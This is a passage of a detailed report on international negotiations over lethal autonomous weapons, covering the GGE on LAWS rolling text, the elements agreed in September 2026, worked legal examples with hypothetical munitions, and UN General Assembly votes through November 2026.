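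The rolling text and the draft articles both refer back to existing law. The test in the draft articles is whether the weapon has any lawful use. The rolling text's ban on use instead applies to the attack a commander is planning, so it can prohibit a strike near a port while allowing the same weapon over open sea.

### A radar-hunting munition under the five tests

Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition over an area 20 kilometres square. It circles for up to six hours and compares any radar signals it detects with a stored library of signals from a particular type of air-defence radar. When it finds a match, it dives at the source and explodes. The crew can call off the attack by radio. If the munition finds no match within six hours, it destroys itself. Its developers have tested it extensively, and the library doesn't change after launch.

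This counts as an autonomous weapon under the GGE on LAWS rolling text of December 2025, but none of the five tests bans it outright.

The ICRC's ban on targeting people doesn't apply, since the profile describes a radar, and the ICRC lists military radars among objects that are military by nature. The six-hour mission is more of a problem, because a mobile radar moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 240 kilometres in that time, 12 times the width of the area. A radar that was in an empty field at launch could be next to a block of flats when the munition finds it. The ICRC might therefore accept the weapon only for a shorter mission or a smaller area.

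The European proposal puts the munition in the regulation tier because the crew and its officers keep it within a chain of command. It has at most two of China's five characteristics, since it is lethal and arguably autonomous. The United States and its partners would also regulate it, since a commander can find lawful uses for it. The United States points out that armed forces have for decades used homing weapons that lock on to a target after launch, without legal controversy. Under the rolling text, the crew may use it where they can anticipate and limit its effects.

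A munition that updates its target model in flight could add signals that seem to belong to the same air-defence network. This would be useful militarily because a fixed library of signals is useless against a radar that switches to an unfamiliar one. After three hours, the munition may have learned to recognise a disguised military radar, but it may also have added the weather radar at a nearby airport, which happened to transmit at the same times. The crew can still call off the attack, but they can't see what is now in the library.

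The table applies the wording of each proposal to both versions. Its sponsors might argue for a different verdict.

| Proposal | Fixed library | Library that updates in flight |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC, 2021 | Regulated, perhaps with a shorter mission or smaller area | Probably banned as unpredictable |
| European states, 2022 | Regulated | Not banned, but unlawful to use unless it meets the conditions on foreseeability and human approval |
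| China, 2022 | Regulated | Still regulated |
| United States and partners, 2023 | Regulated | Still regulated, with fewer lawful uses |
| Rolling text, backed by WP.5 | Lawful where the crew can anticipate and limit its effects | Unlawful on more missions |

The clearest change is under the ICRC's test. The developers know how the munition learns, but they can't predict which signals it will have learned to attack by the fifth hour. They might bring the munition back into the regulation tier by restricting its updates, for example to small changes in frequency that they have already tested.

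The European ban still doesn't apply, because people launched the munition and can stop it. But the munition would probably fail two conditions in the regulation tier. The crew can no longer foresee what it will do, and a new type of target looks like a substantial change to the mission that a person should approve. Breaking a condition makes the use unlawful, as breaking a ban does, but the developers could fix the problem by sending each proposed update to the crew for approval. The French ethics committee's definition would be stricter, since a munition that rewrites its own target list may count as changing its rules of operation.

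Under China's test, the munition now has at most three of the five characteristics, because it may also count as evolving. Removing the radio link would add a fourth. The ban would still not apply, because a munition that looks for radars doesn't kill regardless of its target. China's proposal would therefore not ban a lethal weapon that nobody can stop and whose learning nobody can predict, although the weapon would no longer be "acceptable".

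Under the draft articles, whether the updating version is unlawful by nature depends on whether it has any lawful use. It isn't, because a commander might still use it in a remote area with no civilian radars. The draft also requires developers to make a weapon's effects "capable of being anticipated and controlled" in the circumstances of its use. If reviewers decided that no testing could achieve this, the design would be unlawful. Under the rolling text, the crew would have to make a similar judgement before each mission, and near an airport they should probably decide they can't launch.

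### Empty bans and redundant bans

The main objection to the Chinese and European bans is that they may cover no real weapons. Few commanders would want a weapon they cannot stop and that attacks regardless of target, since it might attack their own troops. A government could accept such a ban without giving anything up. It could also exempt almost any new weapon from China's ban by giving it an off switch.

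Chinese delegates disagree that their definition is narrow. In interviews for a study quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, they said they expected rapid progress to make weapons with no human oversight possible soon, especially in the United States. This is a reasonable argument for banning a weapon before anyone has built it, but it applies only to the autonomy criterion. The ban still wouldn't cover a weapon with no human oversight if it could distinguish between targets.

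China also made the political argument that general prohibitions could undermine legitimate defence and the peaceful use of the technology, and that a broader discussion would produce more disagreement and might achieve nothing. This is somewhat persuasive in a forum that works by consensus. However, China's test is a poor match for its chosen model, the protocol on blinding lasers. That protocol bans a laser even if blinding is only one of its combat functions, whereas China would ban a weapon only if it had five characteristics at once.

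The European sponsors can instead point out that they described their paper as a possible structure rather than a complete package, and that most of its content is in the regulation tier. If the conditions in that tier are strict enough, an almost empty ban may do little harm. For example, they would probably stop the crew from using the updating munition without human approval. But the conditions contain words such as "appropriate" and "sufficient", and each government would decide for itself whether its weapons met them.

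A different objection to the draft articles is that they ban only what is already illegal. An army already may not use an inherently indiscriminate weapon, and repeating this in a document that creates no obligations doesn't seem to add much. The dispute over whether existing law is adequate was at the centre of the talks by 2021, according to Human Rights Watch (2021).

The United States replied that governments should first work out how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and then look for gaps. On this view, the draft articles explain what commanders and developers must do to comply with the law, rather than just repeating it. The United States also warned that new bans could hold back precise weapons and leave armies with older ones that kill more civilians.

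The precision argument works better against some bans than others. The American examples include the Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot systems, which shoot down incoming missiles faster than a human gunner could. The ICRC's ban on targeting people wouldn't affect this use. But the draft articles would also let a commander operate an autonomous weapon in an area to keep enemy forces out. That sounds more like a minefield than a missile defence, and the ICRC's ban would prohibit it if the weapon fires at soldiers.

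The United States also argues that rules should depend on how people use a weapon rather than on how sophisticated its software is. It compares the choice of algorithm to the choice between solid and liquid rocket fuel, which makes no difference to the law of war. The comparison is a sensible warning against technical definitions that soon become obsolete, but it fails for the updating munition, because a software change can leave the crew unable to tell what they are attacking. The draft articles do address this problem, but through their requirements for reliability and testing.

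A redundant ban might still be useful if it applied earlier than existing law does. During the 2022 talks, New Zealand suggested a general prohibition on inherently unlawful weapons instead of one on their use, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 4*. A general ban could stop a weapon before an army bought thousands of units. The 2023 draft articles included rules on design, but their final article makes it hard to see how those rules could bind a government that thinks existing law restricts only use.

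The rolling text is open to the same objection, since it bans effects that people cannot anticipate and limit "as required by" existing law. The ICRC proposed its two additions partly so that the text would not "merely restate" the law. A ban on targeting people would go further than existing law because it would also prohibit otherwise lawful strikes. This gives the ICRC a reason to include the ban and governments that consider existing law sufficient a reason to exclude it.

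## The elements agreed by the expert group in September 2026

The expert group, the GGE on LAWS, began 2026 with a version of the rolling text dated 18 December 2025. The whole text was provisional because the group had agreed that no formulation had consensus until all of them did. In den Bosch explained his latest changes to observers in an online consultation that January, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026). UNODA (2026) lists a June rolling text and two drafts of the group's final report, from July and 3 September. Delegates adopted the final report on the night of 4 to 5 September.

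The December draft shows the two tiers at their fullest, before the cuts of the last week.

### How the December draft sorts its rules

Part I of the draft defines autonomous weapons, and Part II restates that humanitarian law applies to them. Parts III to V set out the rules.

| Paragraphs | Place in the two-tier structure | Content | Main verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| III.1 to III.4 | Prohibition tier | Bans on some weapons, on some uses of any autonomous weapon, and on making or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully | "is prohibited", "shall refrain" |
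| III.5 to III.8 | Regulation tier, conditions on use | Compliance with humanitarian law, human judgement and control, and measures to secure them | "may only", "is needed", "should", "must" |
| IV | Regulation tier, life-cycle measures | Legal reviews, testing, training and steps against bias | "should" |
| V | Regulation tier, accountability | Responsibility of states and individuals, and the handling of incidents | "must", "should" |

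The draft has no headings for the tiers, and readers could sort a few paragraphs differently. Paragraph III.5, for example, allows armed forces to use autonomous weapons only in accordance with humanitarian law. This reads like a condition, but it also forbids every use that breaks that law.

The four bans work in different ways. III.1 applies to the weapon itself and prohibits "in all circumstances" the use of autonomous weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot comply with humanitarian law for some other reason. III.2 applies to the circumstances of an attack. III.3 applies to the choice of target and prohibits directing an autonomous weapon at civilians or civilian objects, however accurate the weapon is.

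III.4 would apply before any attack. States would refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law. They could keep only the minimum number necessary for training and developing countermeasures, and would have to destroy those weapons afterwards.

### The ban on effects that people cannot anticipate and limit

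III.2 is the central ban. It prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. Let x be a weapon and c the circumstances of an attack, including the place, the time and who else is nearby. Let A(x, c) mean that the people responsible can anticipate the weapon's effects there, and L(x, c) that they can limit them, in both cases as well as the law requires. The use of x in c is then unlawful if

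¬(A(x, c) ∧ L(x, c))

The symbol ¬ means "not", so an attack is unlawful if either condition fails. The grammar would also allow a narrower ban, only on weapons whose effects people can neither anticipate nor limit. But that reading fits badly with the reference to what the law requires, because humanitarian law doesn't excuse an attacker who foresees unlawful harm and attacks anyway.

Suppose a munition searches for armoured vehicles and attacks the first one it recognises. In tests, its software mistook one civilian lorry in a hundred for an armoured vehicle. A commander considers sending it to a desert track, where one lorry will pass during the mission, or to a motorway, where 300 will. If no real armoured vehicle turns up first and the errors are independent, the chance that the munition hits a lorry is:

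- **Desert track:** 1 − 0.99 = 1%.
- **Motorway:** 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The munition and its software are the same in both places. Its use may be lawful on the desert track, depending on the target's military value and the commander's other options, but it is almost certainly unlawful on the motorway. The commander there can anticipate the effects quite well, since the munition will probably destroy a lorry, but cannot confine them to military vehicles.

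The commander might still make the motorway attack lawful by changing the circumstances. Limiting the munition's search to the short period in which three lorries pass would cut the chance of hitting one to about 3%. Closing the road to civilian traffic would reduce it further. A ban on the weapon itself would apply whatever precautions the commander took.

The same flexibility makes III.2 hard to enforce. Nobody can inspect the munition in a warehouse and say whether its use will be lawful, and the draft gives no percentage at which the risk becomes unacceptable. Commanders would judge whether each attack meets the rule before launching it, and normally their own governments would check that judgement.

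III.1 therefore still has a purpose alongside III.2. It covers weapons that no choice of c would make lawful to use, however careful the commander is.

### What "context-appropriate" control requires

Under III.6, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons within international law. Campaigners and many states had asked instead for "meaningful human control", a term that has no agreed definition but that they use to mean enough human influence over a use of force.

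The word "meaningful" suggests a minimum level of control. If a person approves hundreds of targets without time to look at them, that control arguably isn't meaningful in any situation. Under "context-appropriate", the level required depends on the situation. A ship's crew defending itself against missiles in the open sea might need to do little more than switch the system on and watch, while the same level of control might be far too low in a town. This suits humanitarian law, in which an attacker's duties also depend on the facts. But the term sets no minimum, so a government could decide that very little control is appropriate in a fast-moving battle.

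Some campaigners consider the change of wording a loss. A September side event listed by UNODA had the phrase "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, was less negative about the substance. Its representative told the group on 3 September that the draft preserved specific measures for exercising meaningful human control, according to the UN transcript of the afternoon session. The wording would matter less if those measures were compulsory.

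III.7 lists the measures states should take, including keeping the weapons under a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations, particularly as they relate to how the weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

They should also limit the scale of an operation, including the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The motorway example shows why the draft lists these separately. A shorter mission or a smaller area reduces how many lorries the munition encounters, while a narrower target type might reduce how often it misidentifies one. A limit on engagements caps the damage when the software fails. If a launcher with ten missiles used the same software, it would attack three of the 300 lorries on average (300 × 0.01). With a limit of one engagement, it could hit only one before a person had to decide whether to continue.

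Under another measure, states should ensure that the system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This would stop a munition from adding new kinds of radar to its target library in flight unless somebody approved them, but it wouldn't stop the software from learning to fly around a storm. In the summer draft, in den Bosch changed the threshold to "material" modifications because he found words like "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous, according to the UN transcript of the morning session on 3 September. "Material" may not be much clearer, since engineers and lawyers could still disagree about whether a given update qualifies.

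Under the deactivation measure, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapons in time "and/or" that the weapons have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. A munition that nobody can recall would therefore satisfy the measure if it had a self-destruct timer. Unlike the 1996 mine rules, the December draft sets no time limit or failure rate for such a mechanism.

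The last measure would confine the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects. By August, the draft no longer included the limit to military objects.

The draft uses "should" for all these measures, so it treats human judgement and control as necessary but only recommends the means of achieving them. On 3 September Stop Killer Robots warned that the newest wording might make the measures look optional, when they ought to be a baseline for later negotiators to turn into legal duties. The campaign wanted states to prohibit any system that nobody could use in accordance with the measures. That would move the control requirement into the prohibition tier, where a weapon that failed to meet it would be unlawful.

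The 3 September draft also added the words "as feasible" to a paragraph on the factors people should consider when exercising judgement. Sri Lanka's delegate objected that this turned a legal duty into "a discretionary operational preference". She feared that armed forces could say human monitoring was infeasible in intense fighting, which is when the case for autonomous weapons is strongest. Humanitarian law also requires only feasible precautions, but in addition to duties that apply regardless of feasibility, whereas the draft sets no fixed minimum of human control.

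Delegates dealt with the control paragraphs in informal evening meetings that have no public transcript. According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted text affirms that human control and judgement are necessary to comply with the law.

### Reviews, testing and responsibility

Part IV of the December draft covers what states should do before and between attacks. They should conduct legal reviews to determine whether international law would prohibit a weapon's use in some or all circumstances. They should test the weapon, including in realistic simulations, and train its operators and their commanders. They should also try to reduce unintended bias, for instance in data sets, and automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

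Legal reviews complement the central ban. A reviewer can't know where a commander will send the munition, but can conclude that it is suitable for empty desert and not for roads with civilian traffic. The commander then starts with some idea of which circumstances are dangerous. The findings only help if they reach the people who plan attacks, which is one reason the draft calls for states to ensure that those people understand a weapon's limitations.

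States should also review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon chooses targets or what effects it has. Otherwise an army could approve one version of the software and use a different one in war. In September, Russia called the paragraph on modifications redundant, and the United States could not accept it. The British delegate said the wording tested whether the modification complied with humanitarian law, when it should have tested how the modification affected the weapon's ability to be used lawfully. Brazil considered the paragraph "absolutely central" and recalled that the American delegation had earlier suggested alternative wording.

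Under Part V, responsibility and accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". States must ensure individual accountability, including by operating the weapons within a responsible chain of human command, and should provide interfaces that people can understand. The December draft also required effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may have broken the law. By 3 September the chair, Robert in den Bosch, had shortened this requirement to avoid interfering in states' internal matters, and the British delegate pointed out that the purpose of the mechanisms was now missing.

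### The final week in Geneva

The last session opened on 31 August. The UN transcripts are not official records. They come from automatic speech recognition, so individual words may be wrong, but they still show which delegations objected to which paragraphs, and often why.

The chair circulated his revised draft on the morning of Thursday 3 September. Many delegations called it balanced and said they could accept it. Norway's delegate compared it to a "razor-thin landing zone" and said that weakening the text further would make it hard to land. But by the end of the afternoon, the chair had set aside most of the disputed paragraphs, including two of the three bans on use, for later discussion.

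On Friday he asked delegates to "stop the clock" and reconvene at half past seven in the evening, according to the United Nations transcript of that session. Diplomats do this to finish a meeting after its deadline while still treating it as the same day. The official date of adoption is therefore 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. The text was not yet public when the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

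Delegates disagreed about whether the bans should use the word "prohibited". Russia proposed that the weapons in the first ban "must not be used", which it described as a change of style suited to an expert report. Norway's delegate conceded that both versions forbade more or less the same thing, but thought "prohibition" better reflected the two-tier approach. Switzerland, Cuba, Austria, Panama and Peru also defended the original wording.

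Using "must" in the bans can weaken the ban-and-regulate structure even if the meaning stays the same. The draft also uses "must" for duties such as ensuring accountability, so readers could no longer identify the prohibition tier by its wording, and later negotiators would have no ready-made prohibition to copy into a protocol. On Friday Türkiye listed paragraphs 31 and 32, both bans, among the "formulations expressed as must", which suggests that Russia got the wording it wanted.

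The transcripts don't show how the group finally worded the central ban. On Thursday it was paragraph 32, and the United States said it had "significant editorial suggestions" for it and for the ban on attacking civilians, which it thought overlapped with neighbouring paragraphs. By Friday the paragraph on legal reviews had moved from 38 to 37, so the drafters had removed or merged an earlier paragraph. Human Rights Watch describes the adopted text more generally, as containing restrictions on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

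### A definition based on what a weapon can do

The definition of an autonomous weapon changed several times in the group's last year. In September 2025 the draft covered weapons that could "select and engage a target" without intervention by a human user. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes whether to add "identify" as one of the most debated questions of that session. The December draft included the word. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) quotes the draft as referring, by June 2026, to weapons with "functionally integrated technological components that can identify, select, and engage a target".

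The key words in paragraph 25 of the final version are "is capable of", which mean much the same as "can". Before the group adopted the text, its chair, Robert in den Bosch, read out the group's understanding that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, not on its intended purpose or primary function. He added that the group had considered proposals based on purpose and function and had not adopted them.

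The capability test deliberately departs from the CCW protocols on lasers and mines, whose definitions depend on what the designers intended. Under a similar definition, the maker of an armed drone could say that its primary function was surveillance and that its ability to attack unaided was incidental. The capability test rules out that argument, and inspectors can in principle observe what a weapon is able to do.

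The definition covers many weapons because it depends on what a weapon is capable of. It includes missile defences with an automatic mode, which few people want to ban. Taken literally, it also includes a munition whose operator always chooses the target by hand, as long as the munition could choose one itself. A government can accept such a wide definition if meeting it has few consequences. Under the agreed elements, whether a particular use is unlawful depends on the circumstances for most weapons.

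The chair also recorded how to interpret a sub-paragraph on "specific group of targets". It distinguishes between targets that people have picked out and a category within which the weapon selects targets. If a commander identifies a particular tank formation and sends a munition to attack it, the formation is a specific group by the chair's account, which implies that the munition is not acting as an autonomous weapon under the definition. If the commander instead sends it to attack any tank in a valley, the tanks are only a class of potential targets, and the definition still covers the weapon.

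The distinction makes sense when the commander can see the formation. It becomes less clear if the formation scatters or civilian vehicles join it before the munition arrives. The weapon must then determine which vehicles belong to the group, which is close to identifying targets on its own. The chair's explanation sets no limit on how large or mobile a specific group can be. A government that wanted to keep a weapon outside the rules would have a reason to interpret the phrase broadly.

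It is also unclear whether a weapon is "capable of" something that its software doesn't yet allow. A manufacturer might sell a drone with the necessary sensors and computer, then add autonomous attack in a later update. If only the installed software counts, that update could turn the drone into an autonomous weapon with no change to its hardware. Reviewing modifications would catch this, but Russia and the United States had both objected to the paragraph on such reviews.

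Nigeria called the definition clear, functional and technologically neutral, according to another United Nations transcript. The ICRC (2026) had described the version in the July draft as "workable and principled" and asked states not to narrow it. Greece would have preferred to keep a reference to lethal force. A representative of Nottingham University had the opposite objection to the 3 September draft. She thought it gave weapons that kill priority over those that injure people or destroy objects, although humanitarian law protects against both. The chair later explained that the sub-paragraph on this point concerns a system's effects and should be read as a package with the rest of the definition.

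### What the group removed

The best-documented deletion is the paragraph against making and transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully. In den Bosch explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. Replacing it with "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations, so he removed the paragraph and suggested that it might return in later negotiations.

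At least nine delegations expressed regret or concern about the paragraph's deletion. Cuba claimed that the paragraph had majority support. Germany accepted the deletion but said for the record that it still considered the issues in the paragraph an integral part of any future negotiations. The representative of Nottingham University proposed keeping at least a sentence asking states not to make or transfer the weapons whose use the text prohibited.

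The deleted paragraph would have applied only to weapons that "cannot be used in compliance with" humanitarian law, a much smaller group than weapons that are unlawful in some places, so it would have covered less than its critics sometimes imply. A state could still have made the munition that misidentifies lorries, because it could be used lawfully in the desert. But the deletion matters for the weapons the paragraph did cover. A government may now build and store them without departing from the bans on use, and stockpiled weapons are hard to resist using in an emergency. The 1995 laser protocol at least prohibits transfer as well as use.

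The references to design and development were also removed, according to Human Rights Watch. The December draft had required states to take its prohibitions and measures into account in the "design, development, and use" of autonomous weapons. Russia called this paragraph redundant too. Brazil replied that the idea appeared nowhere else in the text and that the design phase was "the most critical phase" for ensuring compliance later. Pakistan's delegate argued that if the paragraph was redundant, keeping it would do very little harm.

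Brazil's point is a strong one for the measures on control. A crew can call off an attack by radio only if the weapon has a radio link built in, and a munition's designers largely determine whether it can change its own targets. A commander can shorten the mission or choose another location, but can't add an off switch just before the attack.

Russia accepted some reference to design and proposed adding a passage from the group's 2019 report. Under that passage, states would consider risks such as civilian casualties, loss of control of the system and acquisition by terrorists during design, development, testing and deployment. South Korea thought this could replace the disputed paragraph. The passage asks states to consider risks, whereas the deleted paragraph would have asked them to take the bans and conditions into account from the start.

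Another group of deletions concerned four technical terms. The December draft contained none of them, so the terms came in later and went out again. The representative of Nottingham University proposed these definitions:

- **Traceability:** recording, retaining and reconstructing a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour.
- **Reliability:** the probability that a system functions correctly and has its anticipated effects.
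- **Predictability:** being able to anticipate its outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions.
- **Explainability:** being able to understand its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under those conditions.

The chair had removed explainability by 3 September. The United States then said it would prefer to delete the whole sub-paragraph containing the other three terms. Israel supported this, arguing that it was unclear what standards the terms set or how they related to humanitarian law. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability is not a realistic requirement for a learning system and asked for a qualifier such as "reasonably". Human Rights Watch reports that the adopted text mentions none of the four terms.

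Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for absolute predictability, but that people can anticipate a weapon's effects only if its behaviour is predictable to some extent. Switzerland asked how armed forces could estimate civilian harm from a system whose effects they could not predict. If they are right, any ban that requires users to anticipate effects already requires some predictability, so removing the word changes less than it seems to.

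Traceability is different, because a commander can comply with the central ban without keeping any record. After a strike on a lorry, investigators would want to know what the sensors detected and which version of the software was running. Without this data, they may be unable to tell whether the software failed or the commander sent the weapon to the wrong place. Pakistan said it failed to see how states could ensure accountability without traceability.

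Human Rights Watch also reports that the group removed the December draft's call for "due regard for ethical considerations" when people assess an attack, and narrowed the text from all international law to humanitarian law. The narrower scope could matter for police use and border security, where human rights law is usually the main constraint. When in den Bosch later presented the agreed elements, he described them as requiring compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". This may be slightly wider than humanitarian law, but it still leaves out ordinary policing.

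Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening of the text to certain states, "including Russia and the United States". The transcripts partly support this, since both countries objected to several widely supported paragraphs. But Israel, Türkiye and India also raised objections, and the United States offered alternative wording. On the bias paragraphs, the American delegate suggested dropping a qualifier, which left the recommendation stronger than the chair's version.

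### Whether the elements add anything to existing law

Statements by the text's defenders support the objection that the bans repeat existing law. Switzerland defended the wording of the first ban by pointing out that it followed the preamble of the CCW. Pakistan recalled that delegations had always assumed agreement was strongest on the part of the draft that restated existing law. In den Bosch changed another paragraph to match the same preamble because every party had already accepted that language.

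The American delegation said that in the drafting it had been keeping "must" for paragraphs it thought reflected a current legal obligation, and it wanted "need to" for one it thought did not. Any state in the group can block agreement, so this position strongly constrains the text. The strongest verbs end up in the paragraphs that change existing law the least, while new ideas remain mainly as recommendations.

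Türkiye went further in a statement before the adoption on Friday, calling the text "a technical reference". It said it was ready to join the consensus on the understanding that the elements neither create new legal obligations nor alter existing ones. It read the "must" paragraphs, including 31, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 42, as reflecting existing obligations that apply to each state only to the extent that it already has them. It also declined to acknowledge that the paragraphs reflect customary law, the unwritten law that binds states whatever treaties they have joined.

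The language of the paragraph on legal reviews came from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and obliges its parties to review new weapons. For those parties, the paragraph repeats an existing duty. Türkiye is not a party, so an unqualified "must" could have gone beyond its existing obligations. Its statement rules this out by leaving each state to conduct reviews according to its own obligations. Whether the elements merely restate the law therefore depends partly on the state.

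Türkiye also interpreted the provisions on human control as setting no standard beyond existing humanitarian law and not requiring constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's operation. It added that the provision on mission parameters leaves room for autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human has authorised beforehand. Most supporters of human control could accept this, but self-protection may prove more contentious if it includes firing at whatever threatens the system.

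Türkiye's statement shows how little the country thought it was conceding, though it doesn't change the text for other states. Türkiye said the report's qualifiers were essential for it to join the consensus. Russia took a similar position the following week, according to the UN transcript of the review conference's preparatory committee. It welcomed the report but saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions, and it wanted to leave the forms and methods of human control to each state.

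In den Bosch told the same committee that the agreed elements were "a monumental result". He stressed that the group had reached a common definition and specified how people exercise judgement and control. He also argued that the rolling text had moved delegations from political positions to legal, military and technical questions. The transcripts partly support this claim, because delegates spent much of the last week discussing what particular words would require of an operator or a reviewer.

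Austria was less enthusiastic, which perhaps makes its assessment more persuasive. Its delegate complained that the outcome was well below expectations, the text had lost important paragraphs, and a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. She still called the common understanding on core elements "no minor feat" and a solid basis for the next step. Austria wanted legal clarity to avoid a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations".

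That is a good argument for a shared text even where the law stays the same. Existing law requires a commander to take feasible precautions but doesn't mention how many engagements a weapon may carry out alone or whether it may rewrite its mission. The elements give governments a common list of such measures to compare their practices against. They also record that the discussion should cover a wide range of weapons, defined by capability. But Türkiye's statement shows the limits of the argument, since it is itself a national interpretation, attached to the text before the group adopted it.

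Switzerland suggested another way the text could go beyond existing law. Many of the life-cycle measures say only that states "should" do something, so they need not be limited to what the law already requires. A state can recommend good testing or training for its own sake. The United States, by contrast, asked for a clear link between each measure and compliance with humanitarian law. Ireland and Pakistan were willing to consider such a link, provided the measures stayed in the text.

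Austria considered the elements useful mainly as a basis for negotiating a protocol, and warned that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve the issues left open in the last week. Türkiye had said that the group's work should be neither a step towards a legally binding instrument nor the basis for one. The November mandate did not settle the instrument's legal force, so both governments could keep their positions.

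## General Assembly votes and the November 2026 mandate

In November 2026, the CCW's parties met for their Seventh Review Conference to decide what to do with the agreed elements. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the conference did not open treaty negotiations. A month earlier, 163 states had voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The CCW's consensus rule explains much of the difference between the two results. The rest comes from how little a government commits to by voting for a resolution or accepting the two-tier approach.

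### The General Assembly resolutions of 2023 to 2026

Austria and ten other countries brought the first resolution on autonomous weapons to the Assembly in 2023. Every UN member has a vote there, while about a third have not joined the CCW. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini Symposium*, the Austrian ambassador Kmentt (2026) told a meeting of governments in the Asia-Pacific that gaps in the convention's membership are particularly large in that region.

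The Assembly normally votes twice on a disarmament resolution, once in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and again in a plenary session. All members can vote in both. The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Resolution | First Committee | Plenary | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | A report by the Secretary-General on governments' views |
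| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Informal consultations in New York in 2025 |
| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Completion of the expert group's elements, "with a view to future negotiations" |
| 2026 resolution | 163 for, 5 against | Still to come in late November 2026 | Negotiation of an instrument |

The 2023 figures come from the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024), and the 2024 figures come from Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. Jones of Stop Killer Robots reported the 2025 committee vote, and the 2025 plenary vote is in the UN library's voting record. The figure of 163 votes in 2026 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

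The share of participating states voting in favour has hardly changed, staying between 90% and 93% in all six votes from 2023 to 2025. The 166 votes in favour in December 2024 were a record, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) pointed out, but 17 more states took part than in the previous year's plenary vote, and the number in favour rose by only 14.

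A vote in favour did not necessarily mean support for a treaty. The United States backed the 2023 resolution because it valued a report reflecting every member's views, but it told the committee that it opposed any parallel process that would undermine the expert group. Russia voted against the resolution as a whole, but the paragraph requesting the report passed by 150 votes to none, with 16 abstentions. The opponents seem to have worried less about the report itself than about what might follow from it.

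In the 2023 resolution, the Assembly expressed concern about an arms race and about the weapons reaching armed groups, but did not propose banning some weapons and regulating others. The 2024 resolution led to the first UN talks on the subject that were open to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Russia also voted against the 2024 resolution and called its goal unacceptable in the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024).

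The talks opened in New York on 12 May 2025. Delegates heard from the expert group's chair and then discussed law, humanitarian concerns, security, technology and ethics, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). As consultations, the talks had no power to draft a rule. Afterwards, Stop Killer Robots urged governments to meet in New York again and to pass a more ambitious resolution aimed at negotiating a treaty in 2026.

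Austria introduced the 2025 draft for 22 countries, including itself, and told the committee that a legal framework with "clear red lines" remained a priority. In resolution 80/57, however, the Assembly called on the CCW's parties only to work towards completing the elements. The phrase "with a view to future negotiations" does not specify a date or a binding result. The Assembly also left further talks to states' own initiative.

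Resolution 80/57 mentions the two-tier approach only in its preamble, where the Assembly notes the Secretary-General's call for a binding instrument of this kind. Noting a call in a UN resolution does not endorse it. The preamble also reaffirms that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which is the closest the resolution comes to a prohibition. Every government in the talks already accepts that rule, so a state could vote for the resolution without taking a position on which weapons to ban.

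The October 2026 resolution seems to have gone further. The ICRC described it as a call by 163 states "to negotiate an instrument", according to Anews (2026). But it was only a recommendation, and any party to the CCW could still block negotiations there.

### The Secretary-General's 2026 target

In October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the ICRC jointly called for new law on autonomous weapons. Guterres wanted states "to conclude by 2026 a legally binding instrument", as Stop Killer Robots reported at the time. Some later accounts describe a weaker target. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), for example, gives 2026 as his deadline for starting negotiations rather than finishing them.

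Guterres and the ICRC renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026, warning that the risks had grown. They asked for bans and restrictions but not a blanket ban (ICTJ, *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules*, 2026). By November it was too late to conclude a treaty that year. Guterres urged delegates in a video message to the review conference to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026).

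### Whether existing law is enough

Russia has been the most consistent opponent of new rules. It told the First Committee in 2023 that international law fully applies to autonomous weapons and does not need adapting to them. It opposed a binding instrument and a moratorium. It also argued that the weapons can be more effective than a human operator and make errors less likely, and complained that the resolution dealt only with risks.

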